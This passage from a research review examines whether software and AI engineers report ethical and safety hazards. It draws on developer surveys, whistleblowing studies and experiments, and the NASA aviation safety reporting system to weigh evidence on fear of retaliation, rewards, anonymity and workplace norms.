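These results are more encouraging than those of the Manchester interviews. About four in five of those who saw a problem had told someone senior more often than "rarely", and most of them thought it had made some difference. However, telling someone senior may mean only a casual remark, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as an ethical issue.

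People who gave their views more often were more likely to say that those views influenced the product (correlation 0.585). Olson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people stop raising concerns when their concerns have no effect. That would fit expectancy theory, because each report that achieves nothing lowers instrumentality, the belief that reporting will lead to results. But influence and speaking up may both increase with seniority, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

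Deadlines seem to matter too. Twenty-two respondents said their employer gave the most consideration to meeting release dates when developing new features, and 14 of them said this interfered with ethics. The group is small, but their complaint resembles the one about the shortened test.

Engprax's *75% of software engineers faced retaliation last time they report wrongdoing* (2023) reports a poll of 280 software engineers, in which 53 percent said they had suspected wrongdoing at work. Of those who reported it, 75 percent said they had faced retaliation the last time they did so. Among those who had stayed silent, 59 percent cited possible retaliation from management and 44 percent from colleagues. The British polling firm Survation carried out the poll for an investigation published by Engprax, a consultancy that sells software audits and investigations.

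Engprax does not say how many people had reported anything. If 53 percent of 280 people suspected wrongdoing, that is about 148, and the 75 percent figure applies only to the smaller number who reported it. If 100 people had reported, the usual margin of error would be more than eight percentage points either way.

Even so, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference from Olson and colleagues, whose respondents mostly felt valued. The word "wrongdoing" probably explains part of the difference. Reporting wrongdoing usually means accusing somebody, whereas an ethical issue could be an app that blind people cannot use, a problem a manager may be glad to hear about.

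In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 developers by smartphone in Silicon Valley and the wider San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. Sixty percent worked at large technology companies. Over half of the respondents had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could help someone spy on citizens, 74 percent said they would still build it, and 26 percent said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

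The survey combined refusing with escalating, although they affect the record differently. When a developer refuses, the work may go to someone else. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a user-experience worker, Francine, who learned that a client of her software company was involved in harming migrant families. She and a co-worker drafted a letter objecting to helping the client. A senior executive answered, in effect, "do your job", and the company eventually hired an outside contractor for the work. Francine was glad not to do it but frustrated that the harm continued. If a company handles hazards this way, the person most likely to report the next one may no longer work on the system.

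### Differences between groups of engineers

In the survey by Olson and colleagues, women were more likely than men to feel their opinions were valued, and Black respondents were more likely to feel this than White respondents. Women also gave their views to senior colleagues more often than men did. Black and South Asian respondents were more likely than White respondents to say their input influenced the final product. These results are surprising because earlier research the paper cites found that minority members speak up less in groups that a majority dominates.

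How the researchers recruited people may explain much of this. In August 2024 they accepted 150 responses from people with software experience, without selecting for anything else. In January 2025 they accepted another 68, seeking out women, people from the Global South, and Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. The combined sample included 62 white men from the Global North and 61 Black women from the Global South. Seventy-two respondents were South African.

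Comparing women with men in this sample therefore largely means comparing Black women in Africa with white men in Europe and North America. Race, nationality and country of residence overlapped heavily, with a measure of association above 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Men from the Global North differed from women from the Global South on all four questions in the table above. Women from the Global South also differed from women from the Global North on whether their views influenced the product, so sex alone cannot explain the differences on that question.

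Olson and colleagues think South African culture may be responsible. They point to ubuntu, a philosophy that emphasises communal responsibility, and to a style of corporate governance that gives employees more say, but they measured neither. South African respondents may also have worked for different kinds of employer or used the rating scales differently. A Black woman in Johannesburg may not belong to a racial minority at work, in which case we can learn little from her answers about a Black woman at an AI company in San Francisco.

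Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed people closer to the leading AI companies and found no particular gender differences. But men made up about 78 percent of their sample, leaving only about 90 other respondents, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. This evidence gives an AI company no good reason to expect more or fewer reports from women or Black engineers.

### Money, visas and the job market

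*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed accounts of what deters software engineers from raising concerns. The researchers ran a survey for 87 days in the summer of 2022, asking people whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They advertised the survey on Twitter, software message boards, channels about software ethics and the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They were looking for people with concerns, and they warn that their results can't show how common any concern is.

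Respondents repeatedly mentioned money. They said that supporting a family or relying on the job made it harder to act, while savings and a lack of debt made it easier. One interviewee no longer needed a salary after receiving life insurance money when a parent died. Another explained that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas who lose their jobs must find new ones quickly or leave the country. In expectancy theory's terms, dismissal has a much more negative valence for them, so an engineer on a visa might stay silent about a hazard that a colleague with the same beliefs would report.

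Retaliation can damage a person's career beyond their current job. An interviewee who had raised concerns about a job-matching application said a director, who could not fire him because he was on a contract, told him his career in the aid sector was as good as over. AI engineers may face the same risk, since their industry is also tight-knit.

Objecting was less of a financial risk for engineers in 2022 than in 2026. *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, 2022) told engineers that they could find other work with little or no gap in employment or loss of pay. In February 2026, Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers feared they might not find another job at all. He also suggested that high salaries make people ignore a good deal (*What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer*, 2026). This is one employer's opinion, but it suggests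 that the best-paid AI engineers, who may have enough savings to survive a dismissal, also have more to lose by it.

Hostile and hierarchical workplaces discouraged people from raising concerns, but so did some friendly ones. Respondents to the 2022 survey complained that a pleasant boss, or an owner's attempts at bonding, made it harder to speak up. One interviewee found it easier to escalate a problem when working remotely because he cared less what his manager thought. Social exchange theory predicts the reverse, that people repay good treatment by speaking up. Perhaps an engineer with a kind manager will readily report a fault in the code, but hesitate to report one that makes the manager look bad.

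Some people who felt powerless resisted without reporting anything. One respondent, asked to build a system to get past spam filters, deliberately built it badly. Another pretended to have done the work. Similar conduct in a safety test would leave the company with a false result and no record that anyone had objected.

### Which concerns people feel able to raise

Widder and colleagues sorted concerns by how much of the organisation's business they challenged. The narrowest were about bugs, followed by intended features, whole products, and finally the organisation's reason for existing. One interviewee reported a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes. Several prominent accidents had made everyone anxious to get the simulations right, and a large investigation traced the problem to a data-entry mistake.

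The same interviewee had a very different experience with a feature a client wanted, which would have rounded down the map coordinates of properties and wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested flagging properties near a boundary for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An interviewee at a payday lender thought it was pointless to object to the business itself because that amounted to asking the founders to close it.

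Reporting that a test was stopped early to meet a release date falls somewhere between reporting a bug and challenging how the company makes money. The engineer may do better by presenting the missing tasks as a gap in the data than by criticising the release schedule. Several interviewees used this tactic. One opposed a system for identifying faces partly because of the risk of surveillance, but told his managers that the team lacked the staff for it and should build an easier one that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. He got what he wanted, but the project's records would show a staffing problem and no mention of surveillance.

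Guidelines can also limit what people say. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied the "license to critique", their term for how free team members feel to raise concerns, including ones that official standards do not mention. Of the 16 people they recruited, 12 worked in three teams at two multinational companies, a technology company and a media streaming service, and four belonged to an activist group. All the teams had discussed AI ethics before the study.

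Each team spent 90 minutes playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game in which players match an automated technology, such as food delivery robots, with a user or event that might cause trouble. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players, one by one, and asked how the game compared with discussions at work. They found that how power was distributed within a group and what was thought to be in "scope" both affected what people were willing to raise. The game could broaden a conversation, but the researchers thought it was unlikely to change products directly. They saw more promise in using it to help people find colleagues who shared their concerns.

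That could matter for reporting because, in the NHS model described earlier, colleagues' support makes a report more credible, and an engineer can't count on support from people whose views she doesn't know. The findings on scope also suggest that a company could lose reports because of the categories on its reporting form. If the form offered only "bias", "privacy" and "transparency", an engineer might conclude that the company wouldn't consider a shortened test of a model's hacking ability a reportable problem.

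Three company teams are too few to establish how often this happens. Two of them had the job of evaluating ethical issues, so their members are probably more comfortable raising concerns than ordinary engineers. *Excuses, Excuses*, a philosophical paper that draws on earlier studies of AI developers, argues that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a strong community they could ask to scrutinize their choices.

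### Who joins the company

A company can receive reports only from the people it employs, so some of the selection happens before anyone sees a hazard. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked six listed considerations and could add their own. Pay ranked first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns ranked last of the six, at 5.01.

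Sixty-five percent of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The survey showed each respondent possible conflicts, such as a military contract, between the companies they had applied to and the issues they cared about. Among those who had some concern about an activity and had applied to a company involved in it, 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply there. Others said that the salary and prestige mattered more, that large companies were all the same, or that someone else would take the job.

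In the survey, 58 percent of men had no concern about military uses of their work, compared with 30 percent of other respondents. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they applied to the five companies. Concern about an issue does not seem to reliably lead people to avoid employers associated with it, let alone to report hazards after they are hired.

Students also underestimated how much their peers cared. Twenty-two percent felt strong concern about working for a company that violated privacy, but only 1 percent thought this was the typical view in their field. If they carry such beliefs into their jobs, they may overestimate the disapproval they would face for speaking up. In the theory of planned behaviour, this perceived social pressure is called the "subjective norm". A company could correct the misperception fairly cheaply by publishing the results of an anonymous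 staff survey.

Refusing a job offer was a common response among the people who described career decisions to Widder and colleagues. When those who object most strongly stay away, the remaining staff will tend to find the company's work more acceptable. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reports that AI developers' values differ significantly from those of the wider public. This difference may affect what developers regard as a hazard.

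Selection can work in the other direction at AI companies, because some people join them to make AI safer. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a filmed interview that he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risks. None of the five companies in the student survey is a specialist AI developer like OpenAI or Anthropic, and the survey's questions covered military work, working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health. The results may therefore apply more to people who build ordinary software than to those who test the most advanced models.

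### Staff at the leading AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who speak up, ran an anonymous survey in mid-2026 for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covered the concerns they could raise, what stopped them from speaking up, how their companies evaluated concerns, and which channels they could use. AIWI promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

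An anonymous survey of this kind has to confirm that respondents work at the companies without identifying them. AIWI planned to recruit through trusted routes, include questions that only insiders could answer, and remove contradictory sets of answers. It made every question optional, including the one about the employer's name. It promised to collect no metadata, but its explanation of these checks mentions monitoring metadata on how people completed the survey. Cautious engineers, whose answers would be the most valuable, might notice the discrepancy and leave the survey.

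For now, outsiders know about these employees mostly through journalists and campaigners. In The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a dozen employees described concerns circulating in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. When one Anthropic researcher resigned publicly that September, a colleague wrote in a group chat that he had only said what they had all been saying. A month later, Mousicos's *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (2026) reported on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. Both accounts are consistent with workers talking freely to each other but saying little where it would be recorded. Six of the dozen employees said that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development, but neither account establishes how many workers had also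 told a manager in private.

### Who answers, and what the answers measure

Interview studies of silence depend on people willing to talk. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people, many of them through personal connections, and interviewed eight. Two asked to see the questions beforehand to get approval to discuss the subject. Many of the teams the card-game researchers approached were reluctant to give them access, citing the sensitivity of their work. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of AI companies and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania wrote about the project. Palisade acknowledged that it had used its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams were over-represented.

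It is hard to know which way self-selection distorts survey results. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 engineers, or 20 percent, fear retaliation. If 10 percent of the other engineers answer a survey but only 5 percent of the fearful ones do, about 11 percent of respondents will be fearful. If the fearful engineers are also angry and 20 percent of them answer, the figure will be about 33 percent. Both patterns are plausible, and a researcher who sees only the completed questionnaires can't tell which has occurred.

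Paying people to take part attracts some who have no strong feelings about the subject, but it can also attract people who lie about who they are. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Software Security Is Your Highest Priority. Do Your Developers Know That?*, warn that paid recruitment services do not always check respondents' identities. Olson and colleagues included simple technical questions, such as which of four items was a programming language, and rejected 38 people for failing their checks, including one who finished the survey in 19 seconds. They also note that non-disclosure agreements may have kept genuine respondents from saying all they knew.

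The studies also measured different things, few of which were reports.

| Study | Subject | Closest measure of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Ethical issues in an employer's software | How often people gave their views to senior colleagues |
| Miklian and Hoelscher | Pressure to restrict people's freedoms | Whether they would refuse or escalate |
| Engprax | Suspected wrongdoing at work | Whether those who reported it faced retaliation |
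| Widder and colleagues, 2023 | Any ethical concern about software | What people remembered doing |
| Martelaro and colleagues | Hazards in AI systems | Whether companies had a reporting process |

To estimate a reporting probability, researchers need to know how many hazards people noticed and how many of those they reported. Engprax came closest to providing these figures, but its announcement omits what share of the people who suspected wrongdoing reported it. Hunt and Ferrario (2022) reviewed how software engineering researchers had treated whistleblowing and found little work on whether it was effective. The existing research tended to treat reporting as a matter of individual morals, which may explain why questionnaires ask about engineers' values much more often than about what they did the last time they noticed a hazard.

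*Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) has better survey items, including statements on whether people can voice their views on ethical practice effectively and whether the relevant institutions would properly address reports of ethical concerns. The first is close to expectancy and the second to instrumentality, so researchers could use them to test Vroom's theory on engineers if they also asked the same people how many hazards they had seen and reported.

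Most of the studies also asked about ethics in general, and safety made up only a small part of the answers. In Olson and colleagues' study, 42 of the 164 coded answers about issues at respondents' companies concerned privacy, and 19 concerned accessibility for disabled people. Some respondents mentioned inadequate testing of accessibility features or of updates, which in one case had led to severe bugs. An engineer may find a failed test easier to report than an unfair product, because she can compare the test with a plan. Or she may find it harder, because the harm has not happened yet and her manager can deny that it will.

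## Employee surveys and experiments on who reports wrongdoing

Researchers have rarely asked engineers how many hazards they saw and how many they reported. Since the 1980s, they have asked the wider workforce similar questions, usually about theft, fraud and waste. Other researchers have described hypothetical wrongdoing and asked people whether they would report it, and a few have staged wrongdoing in a laboratory to see who would report it. The participants were mostly officials, company employees and students, and none of the studies looked specifically at AI engineers.

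### The 2005 meta-analysis

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Some studies asked people whether they would report wrongdoing, and others asked whether they had reported it. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing generally correlated more strongly with the intention to report than with actual reporting.

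Three later publications describe the individual results: *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* (Bjørkelo and Bye), *Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021), and *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023).

| Characteristic | Correlation with intending to report | Correlation with having reported |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Positive | Too few studies |
| Job level | Positive | Positive, but apparently below 0.10 |
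| Job satisfaction | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| A climate that favours reporting | Positive | Positive, at least 0.10 |
| Threat of retaliation | Negative | None found |

Longer tenure, better job performance and more serious wrongdoing also had correlations of at least 0.10 with having reported, and women were more likely than men to have reported. These relationships are weak. Even job satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.19, accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in reporting. Fischer and Gollwitzer add that each result for actual reporting is based on only two to six studies.

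Bjørkelo and Bye doubt that intention and action have such different causes. Studies of real cases usually measure people's attitudes after they have reported or stayed silent, and the experience may have changed those attitudes. Surveys of current staff also miss employees who reported something, suffered for it and left, so the remaining reporters may look more satisfied with their jobs than reporters in general. The meta-analysis found more reporting among people who felt their supervisors did not support them, perhaps because some supervisors withdrew support after the report.

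In 1984, Miceli and Near compared how likely four groups of American federal employees thought retaliation was. Those who had reported outside their agency thought it most likely, followed by silent witnesses, people who had reported only internally, and people who had seen nothing. Some of the external reporters may have expected retaliation because they had already suffered it. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, a review by Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025), concludes that whistleblowing often does significant harm to the people who do it. Fear could therefore have kept many witnesses silent, even though the external reporters thought retaliation more likely than they did.

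Only two studies in the meta-analysis measured both intention and action, and they found almost no correlation between the two (0.05 on average). In one, fast-food workers said whether they would report a colleague who took or gave away French fries, and whether they had reported such a theft in the past year. The correlation was 0.18, but any reports came before the workers stated their intentions, so the study could not test whether intentions predict later behaviour. Bad experiences may also discourage people from reporting again. In a study of bank employees cited by Bjørkelo and Bye, those who had blown the whistle before were less willing to do so in a hypothetical case.

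A proper test would record people's intentions, wait until some of them witnessed wrongdoing, and then see who reported it. As of 2023, Fischer and Gollwitzer knew of no such study.

### American and Indonesian officials

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the employment rules of the federal civil service, regularly surveys federal employees about wrongdoing. In *What Makes You a Whistleblower?*, Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues (2022) analysed the board's 2010 survey, which received more than 42,000 valid responses. About one in ten of the respondents they classified had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the previous 12 months.

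Of these witnesses, 1,764 had reported the wrongdoing and 1,312 had not. Latan and colleagues left out another 601 who had only discussed it with family or friends or mentioned it informally to co-workers. The reporting rate is 57 percent without this group and 48 percent if they are counted as not reporting. Some of the reports may not have been voluntary, because the question covered wrongdoing that people came across as part of their job, as an auditor might.

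The survey also asked everyone how likely they would be to report different wrongdoers, on a scale from one to five. People said they were most likely to report a contractor (an average of 4.41), followed by a co-worker in the same group (4.04), and least likely to report their own supervisor (3.84). An AI engineer whose manager stopped a test early would have to report a supervisor, whom federal employees were most reluctant to report.

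Latan and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with a greater intention to report. The wish to serve the public had the largest coefficient, at 0.302. The coefficients were 0.116 for being taught how to report, 0.109 for the perceived seriousness of wrongdoing, and only 0.080 for the belief that the agency protects whistleblowers.

They repeated the analysis for witnesses who had reported and witnesses who had stayed silent, found no significant differences, and concluded that the two groups did not differ in their intentions. But the analysis compared how closely each factor was related to intention in the two groups, not how willing the groups were to report. The result could have been the same even if the witnesses who had reported were much more willing overall.

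Belief in the agency's protection had almost no relationship with intention to report in either group of witnesses (0.012 and 0.013). Protection seems to have mattered mostly to people who had not recently seen anything to report. Perhaps those who had seen wrongdoing relied on what they knew of their own managers, regardless of what the agency promised.

For the Indonesian study, Latan and colleagues emailed a similar questionnaire to 532 government employees and received 132 usable replies. The results resembled the American ones, except that organisational protection had no statistically significant effect on intention to report. The researchers suggest this is because Indonesia's legal protection for whistleblowers is weak.

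These results are not good evidence of a difference between the countries. The Indonesian coefficient (0.121) was larger than the American one (0.080), but it was not statistically significant because the sample was so small. Its margin of error ran from about −0.02 to 0.28, which easily includes the American figure. The two analyses also used different statistical methods. Weak laws may well discourage Indonesian officials from reporting, but this survey is too small to show whether they do.

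### Real and imaginary cases in one survey

Oelrich compared intentions to report wrongdoing with actual reporting in a single survey. The 2017 survey covered 1,416 employees of companies with at least 100 staff in China, Germany and Russia. Nearly one in five had suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current workplace, and they said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from one to five.

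Oelrich scored a real report as five and silence as one. The average for real cases was 2.70, so about 42 percent of the people in those cases had reported their suspicion. The average for imaginary cases was 3.35. Oelrich takes the difference as a sign that people overestimate their willingness to report, although someone who answers "rather likely" has not made a definite prediction.

The survey measured fear of retaliation by asking about harm at work, a poor investigation and careless handling of the reporter's identity. It also counted "compliance measures", such as a code of conduct, training, a compliance officer and the prospect of sanctions for offenders. Oelrich found that both mattered in real and imaginary cases, but seemed to matter more in real ones. Part of that difference arises because answers about real cases could only be one or five, so they varied more than answers about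 imaginary cases (a standard deviation of 1.98 against 1.14), which makes the coefficients for real cases larger. The table below includes a rough correction, which divides each coefficient by the standard deviation of the answers.

| Factor | Real cases | Imaginary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation, as published | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Fear of retaliation, corrected | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Compliance measures, as published | 0.59 | 0.30 |
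| Compliance measures, corrected | 0.30 | 0.26 |

After the correction, compliance measures matter about equally in both kinds of case, while fear still matters about twice as much in real ones. Oelrich's own checks with a different statistical method give a similar result for compliance measures and mixed results for fear. People may also have remembered more fear than they felt, because fear is a respectable reason for staying silent.

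If the difference is real, surveys that use hypothetical cases will understate the importance of retaliation. A company relying on such a survey might spend its money on training and neglect how it treats people who report. Oelrich's results suggest that training and codes alone would not solve that problem, because employees of companies with more compliance measures were no less afraid.

### What people predict and what they do

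Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, gave 149 students a real decision in a laboratory at VU University in Amsterdam. A stern experimenter told each student about a sensory deprivation study in Rome in which participants had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers had refused to stop when two participants asked. He said he wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic statement to recruit friends, using words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the dangers.

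The experimenter then left the participant alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a university committee that was deciding whether to approve the study. A participant who thought the study was unethical could put an anonymous form in the mailbox.

The researchers also described the situation in detail to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what the average student would do.

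| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement and did not report | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused but did not report | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The share of students who predicted that they would report was about seven times the share who did. Predictions about other students were closer, but still four times the actual share. A company estimating how many engineers would use its hotline might therefore do better to ask them about their colleagues than about themselves.

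Nine of the 14 students who reported had first written the statement as the experimenter asked. An engineer might likewise sign off a shortened test and then report it, so her signature on the results does not mean she had no objection.

The description may have widened the gap by drawing attention to the forms and the ethical question, which participants in the laboratory had to notice for themselves. Those participants also knew that the committee was already examining the study, so some may have thought a report unnecessary. But they risked little by reporting, since they had no job to lose and could do so anonymously.

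Only 9 percent reported in the laboratory, while 42 to 57 percent of witnesses in the surveys said they had, partly because the surveys counted only people who had recognised something as wrong. Bocchiaro and colleagues counted everyone who faced the request. Some of those who wrote the statement may have seen nothing wrong with it. In a survey, they would have said they had witnessed no wrongdoing, so the researchers would not have counted them as silent. People may also remember real wrongdoing better if they reported it. The share of all hazards that people report is therefore probably lower than the survey figures.

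### Traits of people who report

Bocchiaro and colleagues found no significant differences in personality among those who complied, those who refused and those who reported. They measured six broad traits, including honesty and extraversion, and whether people generally preferred outcomes that were good for others. But with just 14 reporters, they could have detected only large differences.

Bjørkelo and Bye cite evidence from studies of employees that whistleblowers are more extroverted, more dominant and more inclined to take the initiative than colleagues who stayed silent. They think these traits probably came before the report, because whistleblowing is unlikely to make a shy person extroverted.

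A person's power over the particular problem seems to matter more than these general traits. In a 2012 study by Miceli and colleagues, people who felt they had leverage in the situation had 2.34 times the odds of reporting, while a proactive personality multiplied the odds by 1.43. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of a finance expert who has influence when reporting budget irregularities but may not have it in a case of age discrimination. Similarly, an engineer who designed a test might report that it was cut short but hesitate to report a security flaw in another team's system.

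This may be why studies disagree about seniority. The meta-analysis found slightly more reporting at higher job levels, and Bjørkelo and Bye cite later studies in which managers, union representatives and safety representatives reported more. Oelrich found no effect of job level, tenure or sex in real or imaginary cases, while older employees were more willing to report in imaginary cases but not in real ones. A senior person may have no special authority over a problem, and a junior tester may know more about it than anyone else. Colleagues also expect union and safety representatives to raise problems as part of their role.

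Moral concerns also influence who reports. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, an article on research by Dungan and colleagues, says that concern for others was the strongest predictor of whistleblowing, both among people who had done it and among those who expected they might. People who cared more about loyalty to their immediate community were less likely to report.

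Colleagues' opinions also affect people's intentions to report. In a study of South Korean police officers, the intention to report internally correlated at 0.42 with what officers thought others expected of them and at 0.37 with their own attitude to whistleblowing. For reporting outside the force, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.25. In a similar study of Israeli army officers, perceived norms predicted intentions better than attitudes did. Both studies used hypothetical cases and hierarchical organisations, so norms may have less influence in a company where engineers openly argue with their managers.

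### Rewards, anonymity and other witnesses

Most experiments suggest that money encourages reporting. Barros (2024), in *Examining Incentive Contracts for Whistleblowing Intentions*, reviewed 35 papers on incentives published between 2006 and 2023, most of which used experiments. Money was the incentive studied most, and most results for it were positive and statistically significant. But the review concerned intentions to report, and people may find it easier to imagine accepting a reward than to imagine what their colleagues would say about it.

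Butler and colleagues ran an economic game with real payments. As Fischer and Gollwitzer describe it, one player was a manager who could "break the law", which earned money for everyone in the organisation but took money from members of the public. Employees had to say in advance whether they would blow the whistle if the manager did this. Reporting cost both the manager and the employee money and did not repay the public, so employees had no financial reason to report unless they were offered a reward. *The Role of Personality in Whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) cites the game as evidence that larger financial incentives produce more whistleblowing.

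The main worry about rewards comes from motivation crowding theory, which holds that paying people to do something can weaken their wish to do it for its own sake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees witness a fraud and 40 of them would report it out of duty. A reward of $100 might persuade 10 of the others. But if it also put off 15 of the 40 by making reporting feel like a slightly shabby way to earn money, reports would fall to 35. A reward of $100,000 might put off the same 15 but persuade 40 of the others, raising reports to 65.

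By this reasoning, payment is most likely to backfire when it is small, when many people already feel a duty to report, and when colleagues would learn of it and question the reporter's motives. An AI company with many safety-minded staff might get fewer reports if it offered gift vouchers for them. It could instead thank reporters and publish the fixes that their reports led to, which would give colleagues no reason to suspect greed.

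Barros also ran an experiment that tested a financial reward for reporting, a financial penalty for not reporting, and both together. Combining them produced no greater intention to report than either alone. Ethical training, closeness to the wrongdoer and how central morality was to the reporter's self-image all made a significant difference. People who liked to display their morality were more willing to report under rewards than under penalties, perhaps because they felt that reporting to avoid a penalty would look less admirable.

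Evidence on anonymity is weaker. The committee's forms in Amsterdam did not require a name, and 91 percent of participants still did not use them, so anonymity alone was not enough to bring in many reports. But Bocchiaro and colleagues did not test a signed form, which might have produced even fewer. The anonymity was also imperfect, because each participant was alone in the room and the experimenter could easily have guessed who had filled in a form. A better experiment would randomly assign people to named, confidential or anonymous channels for reporting the same event.

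In a whistleblowing game by Choo and colleagues, people with nothing to gain from reporting did so much less often when a second insider could also report. According to The Psychologist, a survey by Miceli and colleagues similarly found that people were less likely to blow the whistle if they thought that "someone else would report it" or that their co-workers were afraid to. Some of them may have adopted these reasons afterwards to excuse their silence. Neither study shows how reporting changes as the number of witnesses grows from two to 20, and Fischer and Gollwitzer list the effect of bystanders among the questions that researchers have neglected.

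### Do the findings apply to AI engineers?

The first question in these surveys might screen out the engineer whose test was shortened. Oelrich asked about significant economic crimes. The Merit Systems survey covered illegal or wasteful activities, and the closest of its ten categories to her case was tolerating a practice that poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. She doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, because nobody ran the tests that might have shown it. If she answered "no", the researchers would count her as having seen no wrongdoing.

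Uncertainty will probably reduce reporting. According to The Psychologist, stronger evidence of wrongdoing made people more likely to blow the whistle. The engineer has excellent evidence that the test stopped on day four, but little evidence that this matters. AI companies may therefore hear about broken procedures more often than about possible dangers that no procedure covers. However, when federal employees rated the importance of reasons to report, danger to people's lives scored 4.88 out of five and serious costs to the government scored 4.53. An engineer might also see lethal danger as a very important reason to report, but only if she were convinced that the missing tests concealed one.

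Stopping the test may also be legal. Codes of conduct and training tell employees that bribery is wrong, which may be why they were associated with more reporting in Oelrich's survey. They could have a similar effect on safety reports only if the company also wrote down what counts as an adequate test. Rewards are harder to apply to safety reports. A government can pay a whistleblower a share of the money it recovers from a fraud, but a report about a shortened test recovers no money. A company that paid for every report would attract trivial ones, and a company that waited for proof of harm would have the same problem as the employer whose bonus depended on a predicted failure occurring.

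Colleagues may also sincerely disagree with the engineer. *The Sound of Silence*, a literature review by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, notes that the line between proper whistleblowing and exaggeration is often thin and fuzzy, but assumes that all the complaints it discusses are warranted. That assumption is reasonable for embezzlement. In a dispute over an AI test, though, a colleague may stay silent because they think the remaining tasks would have added nothing, not out of fear or disloyalty. The engineer may then doubt her own judgement, so her colleagues' views could influence her more than they would influence someone who had seen a theft.

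The Amsterdam experiment is the closest parallel, though it did not involve AI. The experimenter admitted that he was worried and could not predict what would happen, but he wanted to go ahead, and the committee had not yet ruled on the study. The students' 9 percent reporting rate is a reason to distrust what engineers say they would do. The share of Bay Area developers who would refuse or escalate could be much lower than the 26 percent who said they would. But the 9 percent rate can't be used to predict how many engineers would report, because the students had only a few minutes to decide, no expertise in the subject and no colleagues to consult.

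Researchers could give engineers at several companies the same account of a shortened test and first ask whether they see a problem with it. They could then ask whether anything similar happened on the engineers' own projects in the past year, and whom, if anyone, they told. The first answer would separate engineers who recognize a hazard but stay silent from those who don't consider it a hazard.

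## What aviation and hospital reporting systems show

Aviation and medicine have run reporting systems for decades, so they show what people report on the job, while surveys and experiments mostly capture what people say they would do or what students do in short experiments. In hospitals, researchers can also compare the reports with patients' records to see what staff left out. The evidence in this section comes from pilots, other aviation workers, doctors and nurses, not from AI engineers.

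### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

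The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA, which cannot penalise pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA began doing so in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for the system.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker fills in a form online or on paper. The top part, called the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and address.
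2. NASA stamps the report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a defective navigation aid, NASA removes the identifying details and sends a warning to an organisation that could fix it. NASA cannot order a repair.
4. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail.
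5. NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing and deletes the same details from its own records.
6. The analysed report goes into a public database, without names, and NASA destroys the original.

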